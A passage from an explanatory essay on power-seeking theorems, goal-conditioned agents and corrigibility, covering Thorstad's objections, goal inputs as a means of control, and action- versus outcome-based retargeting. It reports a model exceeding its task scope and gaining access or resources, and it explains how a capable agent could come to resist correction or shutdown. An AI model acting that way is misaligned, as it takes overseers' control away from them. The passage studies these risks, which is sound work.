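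He also points out that an agent acts on its actual values. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of those numbers would have led it to do something else. This objection is somewhat weaker for a goal-conditioned agent, because an operator can enter a different goal and the same weights will then act on it. But the objection about choice still applies, since the operator decides which goals to enter.

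The amount of power also matters. An agent may need to stay switched on to fetch a cherry, but that gives it no reason to seek control over humanity. Thorstad compares this with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks capable models would probably be similarly restrained. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

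A refusal in conversation is limited evidence about what an agent will do during a long task. OpenAI's reports that GPT-6.1 Astra tended to act outside the scope of its tasks suggest that a model can understand a limit and still exceed it. Those incidents are far less severe than the catastrophe Thorstad discusses, but they fit the more modest prediction that agents will sometimes gain access or resources that help with their tasks.

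### The goal input as a means of control

On a more hopeful view, a separate goal input is what people need to direct a capable agent. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests that separating an AI's world model from its policy could make it easier to design a *corrigible* system, one that accepts correction. In one of its sketches, the AI receives a command, translates it into its own concepts and acts on the result. If people could examine and control this translation, they could check what the AI had understood before it acted.

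This arrangement is appealing because an operator who enters the wrong position for the box-pushing arm can enter another. An agent whose goal is spread through its weights would be much harder to correct, as suggested by Mini and colleagues' partly successful edits to their maze network.

This view is compatible with the retargetability theorem because the two concern different parts of an agent's behaviour. The theorem predicts what an agent will do while it pursues its current goal. If that goal is to reach a distant place, being switched off or given a new goal along the way would prevent the agent from succeeding. The arm has no incentive to protect its old target, but a more capable agent trained differently might develop one. It would then have a reason to resist correction under most of the goals an operator could enter, even though it was built to accept all of them.

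A designer could avoid some of this risk by letting the operator specify actions, such as "turn left", instead of outcomes, such as "get to the mail room". Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of retargeting less worrying because a choice between immediate actions doesn't by itself favour staying active or gathering resources. They add that it is less useful, because the operator would have to do the planning.
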